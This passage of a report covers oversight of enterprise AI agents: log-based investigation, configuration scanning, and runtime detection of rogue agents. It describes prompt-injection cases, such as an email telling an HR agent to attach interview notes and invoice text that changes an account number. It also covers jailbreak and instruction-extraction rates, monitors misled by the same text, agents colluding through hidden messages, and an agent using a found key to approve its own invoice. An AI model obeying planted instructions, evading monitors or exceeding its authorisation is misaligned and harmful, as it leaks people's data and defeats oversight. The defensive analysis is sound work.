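An investigator who uses a language model to read the logs faces a similar problem. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this on 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents cited their sources with short labels. One agent read a bill, paid the account listed on it and cited "in-3" as its source. The tool log showed that the bill contained the account number, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to the bill.

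Two language models acting as investigators first received the logs without the table. In 28 cases there wasn't enough evidence to tell what a label referred to, and the right answer was to say so. One of the models, Sonnet, named a source in 26 of them. It was guessing, but it was right 22 times, so a test that checked only its answers would have rated it highly. Both models gave more answers that were properly supported once they had the table. The experiment covered one simulated setting and simple questions about matching text, but it gives firms a good reason to keep such tables with their logs. It also suggests that reviewers should reject any claim in a machine-written incident report that doesn't cite a record.

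### Reconstructing a failure

A log that keeps only final answers, as a basic chat history might, is rarely enough to explain a failure. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed agent runs and could fully diagnose only 14 (6.5%) from the final answer. The others required linked records of earlier steps, tool calls or the data the agent had carried forward. These were benchmark tasks with fixed requirements, so the share could be quite different in ordinary office work.

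The cause of a failure can be hard to find even with more detailed logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite early results on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best of three methods identified the step responsible in 14.2% of cases. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that one subset of the collection contains 126 failures and 1,099 steps, or about nine steps per failure. Picking a step at random would be right at least 11% of the time in that subset, so the early methods may have done little better than chance.

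Researchers have since built larger test collections. Who&When Pro has 6,257 failures but only about six candidate records per failure (38,140 in total), far fewer than the 40 events assumed here for an ordinary session. TraceElephant has 218 failures and comes closer to that length, with about 27 steps per failure.

A poor result can come from a weak method or from a log that lacks the necessary evidence, and *CatchBench* (2026) points out that the score looks the same either way. Shah and Kathrotia at Google compared different logs of the same kinds of failure. They ran 240 simulated tasks, half normal and half with a planted fault. The faults included an agent reusing an approval after the software had undone its earlier steps, and a summary that dropped one of the user's restrictions.

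| Log | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) | Faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI format | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 118 | 0 | 118 |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that track where each piece of text came from, the number of faults traced to the exact step fell from 118 to 58. This is good evidence that those fields help locate faults. The 118 is less convincing as a forecast, because the researchers designed both the record and the faults, and the faults closely match what the record captures.

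An agent can lose a restriction that its user set, because the software often replaces the earlier text of a long session with a summary to save space. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept on average only 17% of users' restrictions. If a user tells an agent early on not to email suppliers and the summary leaves that out, the agent may email them later. A log of tool calls would show the email but not the lost instruction.

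Even after finding a suspicious step, an investigator can't be sure that it caused the failure. Wang and colleagues describe a method called DoVer that tests this by changing the suspected message or plan and running the rest of the task again. If the failure disappears, there is much stronger evidence that the step caused it. One successful rerun could be luck, so the investigator should repeat it several times. She also needs a test copy of the systems involved, because rerunning the task on the real ones could repeat actions such as emailing suppliers.

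## Checking for misconfigured agents

An audit log can show how the warehouse supervisor saw his colleagues' salaries, but only after he has seen them. The danger was visible in the payroll agent's settings as soon as the clerk shared it, because they showed that 2,000 people could run an agent that used her access and could read the payroll folder. A misconfigured agent is one whose settings allow access or actions that its owner or organisation did not intend. A configuration scan looks for such agents by automatically comparing their settings with a list of unsafe ones, without running the agents or reading anyone's conversations.

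### From settings to a confirmed repair

The scanner first copies each agent's settings from the builder into a table. Each row lists who made the agent, who can run it, how users sign in, and which connectors and credentials it uses. The scanner then checks every row against its rules. For example, the payroll agent would match a rule against sharing agents that use maker credentials, and the scanner would record a finding with the agent, the setting and the rule.

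A large population will produce more findings than anyone can read. At the 15% rate estimated earlier from research on spreadsheets, 15,000 of 100,000 agents would have a wrong setting, and spending ten minutes on each would take 2,500 hours. The scanner therefore has to rank its findings, for example by how sensitive the data is, how many people can run the agent and whether anyone could undo the harm. The payroll agent would rank near the top, far above an abandoned draft with the same setting that only its maker can open.

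Next, the scanner notifies the owner in plain language. "Author authentication detected" would mean little to the payroll clerk, so the message should give the problem and the fix: "Anyone in the firm can use your agent to read the payroll folder. Stop sharing it, or switch it to the user's access, by Friday." Some odd settings are deliberate, such as letting customers use a service agent without signing in, so the owner needs a way to explain them. The organisation can then record an exception, preferably with an expiry date.

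The scanner should close a finding only after it has read the settings again and the rule no longer matches. An owner's reply of "fixed" isn't enough, because the clerk may have corrected one connector and overlooked another, or changed her draft without publishing it. For a serious fault, someone should also repeat the supervisor's question from an ordinary account, in case the agent can still reach the salaries another way.

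### When scans run and how old their data can be

Copilot Studio scans an agent while the maker is building it and again when she publishes it. According to Microsoft, the scan warns her about broad sharing, missing sign-in and use of her own credentials. The warning is well timed because nobody has used the agent yet, but it goes to the person who chose the setting, and she may dismiss it.

Later scans are still necessary because an agent can become unsafe even if no one edits it. Its owner may leave, or the organisation may adopt a stricter rule. Either event can trigger a scan, as can any change to the agent. A regular scan, perhaps nightly, catches what those triggers miss.

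A scan misses any changes that haven't yet reached its table of settings. Microsoft says changes typically appear in Copilot Studio's agent inventory within 20 minutes. Another Microsoft inventory page updates only once every 24 hours and may show deleted agents for up to 48 hours. That page displays at most 500 agents at a time, and its main search box covers only those 500.

If the table updates daily and the scan runs daily, the two delays can add up to almost two days before a fault is noticed, and an agent with 40 sessions a day would run about 80 times in that period. With a 20-minute delay and an hourly scan, the same agent would run fewer than ten times. Old data can also make a repaired agent look faulty, so each finding should show when the scanner last received the agent's settings.

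Rules can stop working too. Microsoft is retiring the table that its published queries used and says it will update those queries, but customers will have to update their own. Microsoft also warns that queries on the older table return nothing if the services that fill it aren't in place. An administrator could mistake that empty result for evidence that no agents are misconfigured. A simple safeguard is to keep a deliberately misconfigured test agent, with no real data behind it, because a scan that doesn't report it is broken.

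### Ten common misconfigurations

In a February 2026 post, Microsoft's security researchers described ten agent misconfigurations they had seen in real organisations. The post promotes Microsoft's own scanning tools and doesn't say how common each fault is, but the faults are plausible and specific.

| Setting | Innocent reason | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company or a large group can run the agent | Sharing widely is quick | People with no need for the agent can reach its data and tools | Share it with a group that needs it |
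| Users don't have to sign in | The maker turned sign-in off for a test | Anyone with the link can use the agent | Require sign-in unless the organisation has approved public use |
| The agent sends web requests directly, without a connector | The maker copied a sample or wanted flexibility | Requests bypass the connector's checks and may travel unencrypted | Use the official connector, or at least require encryption |
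| The agent can email outsiders, or the model picks the recipients | The maker wanted automatic notifications | The agent can send internal data out | Fix the recipients or allow only approved domains |
| Old agents, tools or connections remain active | Everyone forgot about them | Old access still works while nobody is watching | Ask the owner, then remove them |
| The agent uses maker credentials | They were convenient during testing | Users get the maker's access | Use the user's access or a limited account |
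| The agent's instructions or tools contain a password or key | The maker pasted it in to get a connection working | Anyone who can read the agent's definition can copy it | Move it to a secure store and replace the exposed one |
| The agent has tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and that nobody reviews | The maker copied them from another agent | The agent can reach systems it doesn't need | Remove them, or have IT approve them |
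| The model chooses its own steps but has no instructions | The maker thought the agent's name made its purpose clear | The agent drifts from its purpose or follows hostile requests | Write down its purpose and limits |
| The agent has no active owner | The owner left | Nobody maintains it or answers for it | Assign a new owner or retire it |

(Microsoft offers no innocent reason for missing instructions, so the one in the table is a guess.)

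Some of these rules give more reliable findings than others. Whether an agent requires sign-in is a plain fact. The MCP rule flags every agent that has an MCP tool, so its findings are only a reason to look at those agents more closely. The rule for missing instructions flags an agent whose instructions are blank but would pass one whose entire instructions are "be helpful".

The rules for dormant agents have a 30-day limit, which would flag an agent that the payroll clerk needs only for year-end tax forms. The rule for missing owners looks for disabled accounts, so it would miss the budget analyst's agent after she moved to another base with her account still active.

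Microsoft's post is also unclear about defaults. It says maker credentials are the default in "certain tools", but also that tools in Copilot Studio use the user's credentials by default. The two statements may describe different tools or versions. A scanner should read each agent's actual setting and never assume that the agent still has a safe default.

### One rule in pseudocode

The rule about maker credentials could look like this:

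```
for each agent in settings_table:
    people = count_people(agent.can_run)
    if agent.published and people > 1:
        for each tool in agent.tools:
            if tool.credentials == "maker":
                report(agent, tool, "shared with maker credentials")
            else if tool.credentials is missing:
                report(agent, tool, "could not check")
```

The rule reports the payroll agent because the clerk published it, 2,000 people can run it, and its file connector uses her access. It doesn't report a private agent with the same connector. It stops reporting the payroll agent once the clerk changes the credentials.

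When the software counts the people who can use an agent, it has to look up the members of each group the agent is shared with. If the clerk shared the payroll agent with a single group called "All staff" and the software counted that group as one person, the agent would pass. The software has to repeat the lookup on each scan because people join and leave.

The last two lines prevent a missing value from counting as a safe one. Without them, an agent whose settings the scanner failed to collect would pass.

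The rule will also report some harmless agents. If the clerk's connector could reach only the pay calendar, sharing her access would reveal nothing private, but the rule doesn't check which files the connector can open. Adding that check would remove some false alarms, provided the organisation knows what each folder contains.

### Settings that are dangerous together

Suppose an HR assistant builds an agent that answers emails from job applicants. The agent can read a folder of interview notes and send email, so it could send the notes to an applicant. If it couldn't send email, it could show the notes only to HR staff, who may read them anyway, and if it couldn't read the folder, the most private thing it could send would be a list of vacancies.

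This could happen by accident, if an applicant asks how she compared with the other candidates. It could also happen through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An applicant might add a line to an email instructing the agent to attach everyone's interview notes to its reply. If the agent follows that instruction, it uses one legitimate permission to read the notes and the other to send them.

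A scanner that checks each setting separately would pass this agent. Even ten settings form 45 pairs, so labeling each connector is simpler than writing a rule for every combination. The labels record whether a connector reads private data, brings in text from outsiders, or sends information out. One rule can then flag any agent whose connectors together do all three, and a lower-priority rule can flag those that read private data and send information out. The HR assistant could fix her agent by letting it draft replies but not send them, or by moving the interview notes to a folder it can't read.

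Microsoft gives another example, a help-desk agent that looks up customers' records in a company database. Its maker turned off sign-in because only colleagues were supposed to use it. Without sign-in, the agent can't use each user's own access, so it presumably uses the maker's account or another stored one. Anyone who gets the link could query the database. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten risks but doesn't say which.

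There is some evidence that agents obey instructions planted in files. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested whether popular custom GPTs would use their tools for prohibited actions. Direct requests worked in about 40% of cases on average, compared with 92% when the same request was in another application's text and 95% when it was in an uploaded file. However, the researchers told the GPTs to follow the instructions they found there, and counted a success if any of three attempts worked. An employee who only asks for a summary of a file is probably at less risk than these figures suggest. None of the prohibited actions involved sending private data to an outsider.

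Combinations can also span two agents. One agent might copy interview notes into a shared folder, and another might email every new file in that folder to an outside recruiter. Checking all pairs among 100,000 agents would take about five billion comparisons. A scanner can instead build a map linking each agent to the places it reads from and writes to, then search for routes from private data to the outside. With three permissions per agent, the map has only 300,000 links. Many of these routes will go unused, so these findings need ranking as well.

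### How common the problems are

The large public studies measure misuse or vulnerabilities in agents and add-ons from public stores, so they don't show what share of a company's own agents are misconfigured. Misuse means building an agent for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an agent do harm, even if its maker was honest. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, which may create a vulnerability.

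In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured misuse. They searched OpenAI's public store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using 10,000 common English words, and collected 755,297 custom GPTs. A language model compared each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions with OpenAI's rules and selected 3,166 candidates. Two researchers agreed that 2,051 of these broke the rules, or 0.27% of all the GPTs collected.

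The true share is probably higher. In a hand-labelled sample of 459 GPTs, 74% of those the model selected were actually misused, and it found 83% of all the misused GPTs in the sample. But the sample included only GPTs that had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for risk, so the 83% doesn't account for misused GPTs that scored lower. A misused GPT with an innocent description could easily get a low score. In a separate check, Shen and colleagues found links to malicious websites in 446 GPTs, some of which posed as legitimate services.

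Only 90 of the 2,051 misused GPTs connected to an outside service, as did 18,489 ordinary GPTs. A connector scan that flagged every such GPT would have missed 96% of the misused ones and raised about 200 false alarms for each one it found.

Tests for vulnerabilities produced much higher figures. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues sent seven kinds of hostile request to custom GPTs and concluded that more than 95% lacked adequate protection. Disguising a forbidden request as role-play worked on 96.5%, and 92.9% revealed their instructions. The study describes a sample of 14,904 GPTs, but its counts by category add up to only 4,648, and the percentages match that smaller total. OpenAI's standard models also failed some of the tests, so many of the weaknesses probably came from the underlying models.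 A configuration scan wouldn't report those weaknesses, because the makers' settings didn't cause them.

Wu and colleagues found that 80% of about 96 top-ranked GPTs revealed their instructions after a simple request. This would be harmless for many agents, but if the maker has pasted a password into the instructions, a user may be able to get it by asking.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two online marketplaces in December 2025. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with program code, that people add to an agent. Automatic detectors picked out suspicious skills, and a language model made the final decision, flagging 26.1% of the skills scanned.

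That figure combines malice, carelessness and ambiguous cases. About half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, such as requesting more access than they needed, while 5.2% of all skills had features that the researchers considered signs of likely malice. But only 23 of the 87 riskiest skills showed clear signs of malice when the researchers examined them by hand. Skills that included code were flagged more often than those with instructions alone (41% against 24%). Recently updated skills were no safer than neglected ones. Problems tended to occur together, and 44% of flagged skills had more than one type, so it makes sense to check the whole of any agent that fails one rule.

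Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand. It caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight of the 137 sound ones, so 87% of its findings were correct. That percentage would be much lower in a population where faults were rarer. If 2% of a company's 100,000 agents were faulty, a scanner with the same error rates would find about 1,650 of the 2,000 faulty agents and wrongly flag about 5,700 sound ones, so only 22% of its findings would be correct. A rule that checks a single setting should raise far fewer false alarms than a scanner that interprets text and code.

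### Testing the scanner by hand

Reviewing a scanner's findings reveals its false alarms but not the faults it missed. To estimate those, someone has to choose agents at random from the ones that passed and examine them by hand. If 1% of the passed agents had a fault, the chance of choosing 299 and finding no fault in any of them would be

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

or just under 5%. If all 299 are sound, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed agents are faulty. At half an hour per agent, the test takes about 150 hours. If the reviewers find one fault, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

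A fault rate below 1% among the agents that pass limits how many faulty agents remain, but it doesn't show that the scanner finds 99% of them. Suppose the scanner correctly flags 1,000 faulty agents and passes the other 99,000. If just under 1% of those are faulty, it has missed almost 990, or about half of all the faulty agents.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every fault in the agents they examine. If they notice 80% of faults, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the rate is below 1.25%. Reviewers should therefore try each agent from an ordinary user's account and check what its connectors can reach. Reviewers who only reread the settings table are likely to repeat the scanner's mistakes.

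A random sample may contain very few of the most dangerous agents. If 2% of the agents that passed can both read private data and email outsiders, a sample of 299 will include about six of them. The organisation should test that group separately, using another 299 agents from it if it wants the same assurance. It can also plant test agents with known faults to check whether a particular rule works. This takes less work than sampling, but it won't uncover faults that nobody has thought of.

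If the reviewers find a fault that the scanner missed and someone improves its rules to catch it, the next test needs a new random sample. Success on the old sample would show only that the scanner can now find that fault.

### What a scan of settings cannot see

The agent might pass its scan on Monday, when the payroll folder contains only the calendar and tax forms. If a colleague saves the salary file there on Tuesday, the agent can reveal salaries even though its settings haven't changed. To detect this, the scanner would need information about the folder's contents, such as an accurate sensitivity label on the new file.

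An agent's settings may also show whose access it uses but not what that person can open. To find out, the scanner has to combine those settings with permissions from the file system and any other system the agent reaches.

A scanner also can't tell from the settings alone whether they suit the agent's purpose. For example, sharing an agent with 2,000 people is fine if it explains the holiday policy, but not if it reads salaries. A language model could compare an agent's description with its permissions and point out mismatches, but only if the description is specific.

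The scan also misses agents that aren't in the inventory, and even a listed agent may not get a full check. Microsoft's dedicated inventory in Defender has covered agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, AWS Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and it shows their risk factors and security recommendations where it can. A customer could list an agent from another platform and not get the same advice about it.

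Finally, settings show only what an agent is allowed to do, so its actions need to be monitored too. An invoice agent can have a current owner, narrow permissions and a fixed list of approved suppliers, and still send one supplier's bank details to another. Microsoft therefore uses separate features of Defender to collect audit logs and block suspicious actions.

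## Detecting rogue agents while they run

Organisations need runtime monitoring, which means checking an agent's actions while it runs or soon after, to find rogue agents among the far larger number doing ordinary work. A rogue agent is one that acts outside its authorised purpose, such as an invoice agent that sends bank details to the wrong supplier.

### Four causes of rogue behaviour

The simplest cause is error, as when the invoice agent misreads a decimal point and records a bill for $1,250.00 as $125,000. Nobody meant any harm, and the agent was still trying to do the job its maker gave it.

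Drift happens more slowly, as the agent's working version of its task moves away from the original over many steps or sessions. The invoice agent might save a note that suppliers complain less when its emails mention a payment date, and a month later be promising dates that nobody approved.

An attacker can also supply the instructions, using the prompt injection described earlier. If an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to change the supplier's account number in the ledger, the agent may do so.

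Finally, an agent can exceed its authorisation while pursuing a goal. For example, an agent told to enter every invoice by Friday might reach one that needs a manager's approval, find an old access key in a shared folder and use it to approve the invoice itself. *Sapien* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing rules on agents, cites a similar case that involved no attacker. A web-browsing agent got a "not found" message during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

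These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, divides an attack into four stages. The attacker plants an instruction, the agent adopts it, the agent uses a tool, and the action takes effect. The second stage happens inside the model, so nobody can observe it. Drift can lead to the same action without any planted text. Detection therefore has to start with the action, and investigators can look for the cause later.

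Some odd behaviour is harmless. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of request that fall outside an agent's job. Malicious requests are attempts to steal data or break something. Abusive requests use permitted tools for an unauthorised purpose, such as building a private marketing list from the supplier database. The third kind is merely out of scope, such as asking the invoice agent for a birthday poem. Any test of a detector should include harmless requests, because a detector that flags them all would hide real attacks among false alarms.

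### How OWASP defines a rogue agent

In December 2025, OWASP, a security community led by a nonprofit foundation, published a list of the ten main risks of agents. Rogue agents are the tenth. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), associates them with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the example of a "meltdown" involving an agent from the coding firm Replit. Hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory have separate entries.

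That is narrower than the four causes above, since it focuses on the agent's own conduct. Other organisations have restated the entry in ways that would produce quite different counts. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes agents that drift and agents that someone has compromised. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security-software company Snyk, concentrates on what an agent does after the first intrusion. Two research projects differ even more, with *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) using a broad rule to classify incidents and *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) using a strict one for audits.

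| Source | What makes an agent rogue | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's announcement | Misalignment, concealment, self-directed action | Using the old key counts; the misread decimal probably doesn't |
| Microsoft | Drift or compromise that causes harm beyond the intended scope | The promised dates and the changed account number both count |
| Snyk | A malicious or compromised agent departs from its function or scope | Behaviour after the hidden text takes hold counts; the hidden text itself doesn't |
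| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Harmful or deceptive behaviour outside function or scope, including agents that attackers run | Everything except perhaps the misread decimal |
| *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* | Malicious or completely subverted instructions or settings | One hijacked session may not count |

(The last column is an interpretation, since none of these sources discusses an invoice agent.)

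The categories also overlap in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* classified 451 incidents using OWASP's ten codes and made 964 assignments, an average of just over two codes per incident. An incident can begin as a hijacked goal and continue as a rogue agent. A count of the rogue agents an organisation has found is therefore hard to interpret without its definition of "rogue agent".

### Fixed rules on sequences of actions

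The most predictable detector is a list of written rules. It takes the action an agent requests and a short record of what the agent has already done. It outputs a decision to allow, hold or block the action, with the name of the rule that matched.

Tuan and Sanyal's testing framework contains a definition that works here too. Tuan and Sanyal count a run as compliant only if every step *i* satisfies

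$$a_i \in \Pi \;\wedge\; \text{domain}(s_i) \subseteq \Sigma \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\varphi \in \Phi} \varphi(s_i) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \gamma(s_i, a_i)$$

A run fails if any step fails one of four checks. The action $a_i$ must be on the permitted list Π, the subject matter must fall within the permitted areas Σ, the situation $s_i$ must satisfy every safety rule in Φ, and the action must obey every regulation in Γ. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a bank. It may flag a transaction or file a report, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report about him.

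Many harmful runs consist of steps that are all acceptable separately, so the situation has to include the agent's history. The HR assistant's agent described earlier may read interview notes and may email applicants, but it shouldn't do the first and then the second. A loop that catches this looks like the following:

```
private_read = false
emails_sent = 0

for each action the model requests:
    if action.tool not in agent.permitted_tools:
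        block(action, "tool not permitted")
        continue
    if action.type == "outside email":
        if private_read:
            hold(action, "private data may leave")
            continue
        if emails_sent >= agent.email_limit:
            hold(action, "too many emails")
            continue
    result = run(action)
    log(action, result)
    if result.contains_private_data:
        private_read = true
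    if action.type == "outside email":
        emails_sent = emails_sent + 1
```

When the agent opens the interview notes, the loop allows it and sets `private_read` to true. When the agent then asks to email an applicant, the loop holds the message before it is sent. AARM recommends checking at this point, between the agent's decision and the action, because many effects can't be undone. Checking here also avoids Tuan and Sanyal's objection that monitoring after deployment intervenes only after harm, though the objection does apply to a detector that reads yesterday's log. Such checks can also be fast. Tuan and Sanyal report that Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents enforces its rules in under a millisecond.

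The loop would hold a harmless email telling an applicant her interview time if the agent had read the notes first. It would also miss a leak spread over two sessions, because `private_read` starts as false each time. If the agent saves the notes to its memory on Monday and emails them on Tuesday, the mark has to be stored with the saved text for the loop to catch the leak. The loop also can't recognise private data itself, so the rule never applies to notes without a sensitivity label.

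Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems. Reading any one supplier's address is part of the invoice agent's job, but reading all 20,000 may be the start of a theft. A fixed limit helps only if somebody knows how many addresses the job requires.

Snyk suggests having each agent declare its expected inputs, tools and outputs, so that software can reject actions outside the declaration even when the agent's permissions allow them. This makes sensible use of what the maker knows about the agent's purpose, but Snyk acknowledges that the practice is still emerging and that most teams have never written such a declaration.

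### Comparison with normal behaviour

The second kind of detector scores how unusual an agent's activity is, so nobody has to foresee the harm. It compares new measurements, such as files read per session, hours of activity and recipients of email, with a history of the same measurements for that agent or similar ones.

If an invoice agent normally opens 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 6, then opening 100 is ten standard deviations above normal and deserves attention. Lower thresholds catch subtler problems but raise more false alarms. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off for 0.135% of agents each day, or 135 in a population of 100,000. Real counts are extreme more often than that, because month-ends, audits and staff holidays change how people use agents.

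Many employee-built agents have too little history to provide a baseline for their normal behavior. The Pentagon's agents had averaged about eleven sessions each after five weeks. Comparing an agent with its peers helps when 200 departments run copies of the same agent. It helps much less with the budget analyst's action-list agent, which may be the only one of its kind.

Gradual change can also escape detection. If an agent reads 2% more files every week and the detector updates its baseline weekly, no single week looks unusual, but after a year the agent reads 2.8 times as many files as it did at the start. A second, fixed baseline from the week of approval would expose this. Comparing an agent with its peers fails when they all change together, as they might when a supplier replaces the model they run on.

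Normal behaviour isn't necessarily authorised either. If the payroll agent disclosed salaries from its first day, the disclosures would become part of the baseline. In Snyk's lesson, a fictional agent called Indexer reads a document that resembles ordinary product guidance, then begins ranking documents by how often people open them. Security warnings disappear from the company's search results, even though every action is within the agent's permissions. Snyk recommends checking the agent's results as a whole, for instance by regularly searching for important documents to see whether they still appear.

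Finally, a daily comparison can be far too slow. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital set off trades that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Snyk uses the case, which did not involve a language-model agent, to show how authorised actions can do great damage before anyone steps in.

### A language model that reads the record

Rules and statistics are both poor at capturing what an agent's actions mean. A language model can read the agent's stated purpose, the user's request and the list of actions, then judge whether the actions serve the request. It gives a verdict with reasons, preferably citing the records it relied on. It might notice that the invoice agent emailed bank details to the wrong supplier, even if no rule mentions bank details and the agent sends dozens of emails every day.

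The cost depends on how much the model reads. Under the earlier assumptions of 40 events per session and 2 KB per short record, the records for one session total about 80 KB, or roughly 20,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, checking 180,000 sessions a week would cost $3,600. Reading the full text of those sessions, at 100 KB per event, would cost $180,000. An organisation could have the model read every short record but open the full text only when something looks wrong.

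A short record may not contain enough evidence to judge, and Wang and colleagues caution that even detailed logs don't always. The model has to infer a purpose from the agent's actions if its saved reasoning is missing, and even saved reasoning may not reflect what led to the action.

The text that misled the agent can also mislead the monitor. An invoice containing the words "this payment is already approved" reaches both, and they may share a weakness if they run on the same model. Snyk recommends giving monitoring agents a narrower task, simpler reasoning and no power except to raise an alert. That limits the damage a misled monitor can do, but the monitor can still miss the attack.

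### Analysis across many agents

The fourth detector looks for patterns that no single agent's record contains. It links records from the whole population by shared files, recipients, messages and times. It then outputs a group of agents and the connection between them.

If a firm lets each agent send up to 50 customer records to an outside address, 40 agents could each send 45 to the same new address. Together they would send out 1,800 records without any agent breaking its limit. Adding up the records by recipient would reveal the problem at once.

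Reid and colleagues list several failures that require this wider view to detect. Agents might coordinate through hidden messages, capture shared infrastructure or gain abilities as a group that none of them has alone. They also warn that oversight can be overwhelmed before people can intervene. Snyk describes a milder pattern, in which other agents come to depend on an agent whose work has drifted. Tracking which agents use each other's results would show how far that agent's mistakes could have spread.

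This analysis depends on shared identifiers, which many logs lack, and it can't follow communication over unrecorded channels. It also raises false alarms about legitimate cooperation. For example, hundreds of agents may well send files to the same auditor at year-end. Collecting records from everyone's agents in one place also worsens the privacy problems of audit logs.

| Detector | Input | Output | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
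|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Requested action and recent history | Allow, hold or block | Harm that no rule describes | An unusual but legitimate sequence |
| Normal behaviour | Past activity of the agent or its peers | A score for how unusual it is | Slow drift, or harm from the first day | Month-end |
| Language model | Purpose, request and actions | A verdict with reasons | Missing or misleading text | An odd request that the user really made |
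| Many agents together | Linked records from the population | A group and its connection | An unrecorded channel | Ordinary teamwork |

### Why most alarms are false

All four detectors face the same difficulty when harmful sessions are rare. The Pentagon's agents were running 180,000 sessions a week in April 2026. Nobody has published how many were harmful, so 18, or one in 10,000, is an assumption. A detector that catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce these alarms:

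| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 179,982 | 180,000 |
| Alarms | 17.1 | 1,799.8 | 1,816.9 |

About 17 of 1,817 alarms are real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 18}{0.95 \times 18 + 0.01 \times 179{,}982} = \frac{17.1}{1{,}816.9} \approx 0.94\%$$

or about one in 106. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend 303 hours a week on them, which is the work of nearly eight people. They would also spend most of that time dismissing false alarms, which is poor preparation for noticing a real one.

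Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that catches all 18 harmful sessions raises 1,818 alarms, 99% of them false. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only 17.1 of the 179,982 harmless sessions, or about one in 10,500.

The problem is worse if the detector judges each action separately. With 40 actions in a session and a 1% false-alarm rate per action, the chance that a harmless session sets off at least one alarm is

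$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

if the errors are independent. That would be nearly 60,000 sessions a week. To keep the rate for whole sessions at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one action in 4,000. A vendor's claim of "1% false alarms" therefore means little until the vendor explains whether it counts actions, sessions or agents.

Grouping the alarms by agent makes them more useful. If 1,800 false alarms fell at random on 100,000 agents, the chance that even one agent received three or more in a week would be about 10%, so an agent with three alarms would be well worth examining. In practice, busy or unusual agents set off more false alarms, but reviewers can at least allow for how often each agent runs. If one rogue agent caused ten of the 17 real alarms, reviewers would have ten chances to find it.

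### What a second check changes

A second check examines only the sessions that the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more thorough. For instance, a fast rule might flag every large payment, and a language model could then read the full text of those sessions. In the table below, the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms, and the rows differ in how many false alarms it also confirms. All the rates are assumptions.

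| Second check | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 1,799.8 | 0.9% | 303 hours |
| Lets through 50% of false alarms | 15.4 | 899.9 | 1.7% | 153 hours |
| Lets through 5% | 15.4 | 90.0 | 15% | 18 hours |
| Lets through 0.86% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 50% | 5 hours |

With the 5% check, one person could review every remaining alarm in about half a working week, and one in seven would be real. But the organisation would miss about 2.6 harmful sessions a week instead of 0.9, because the second check would wrongly dismiss some real alarms.

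The 5% figure is plausible only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. If the first detector flags a year-end payroll run because it is unusually large, a second detector that also measures size will flag it too. A language model that reads the request "prepare the year-end forms" can dismiss the flag. For the same reason, running one model twice is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

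The agent's owner can provide different evidence. The payroll clerk can answer "Did you ask your agent to email these 300 people?" in a few seconds. Asking the owner works for errors and drift, but the organisation can't rely on it when the owner may be the person misusing the agent.

Some harm happens before a second check can finish. AARM provides for deferring an action when its purpose is unclear. Delaying a payment for an hour usually does little harm, so the agent can wait for the slower check. Deferring a file read is harder because the user is waiting for an answer. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that opens a sensitive document, after which the security team detects the activity and restricts the agent "before any impact occurs". For the payroll agent, the impact occurs when the supervisor reads his colleagues' salaries, perhaps ten seconds after the agent opens the file.

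### What published tests of detectors measure

A useful detection result includes a description of the test set, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The available results tend to lack at least one of these or come from conditions very different from office work.

The Anthropic test described earlier was large, and customers use the automatic checker it tested. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the checker might catch far fewer than 89% of subtle errors. That figure also doesn't measure how often the checker interrupts harmless work.

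Shah and Kathrotia detected 118 of 120 faults, with no false alarms on 120 normal tasks. That is too few normal tasks to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2.4% at 95% confidence. At the Pentagon's scale, that rate would produce about 4,300 false alarms a week.

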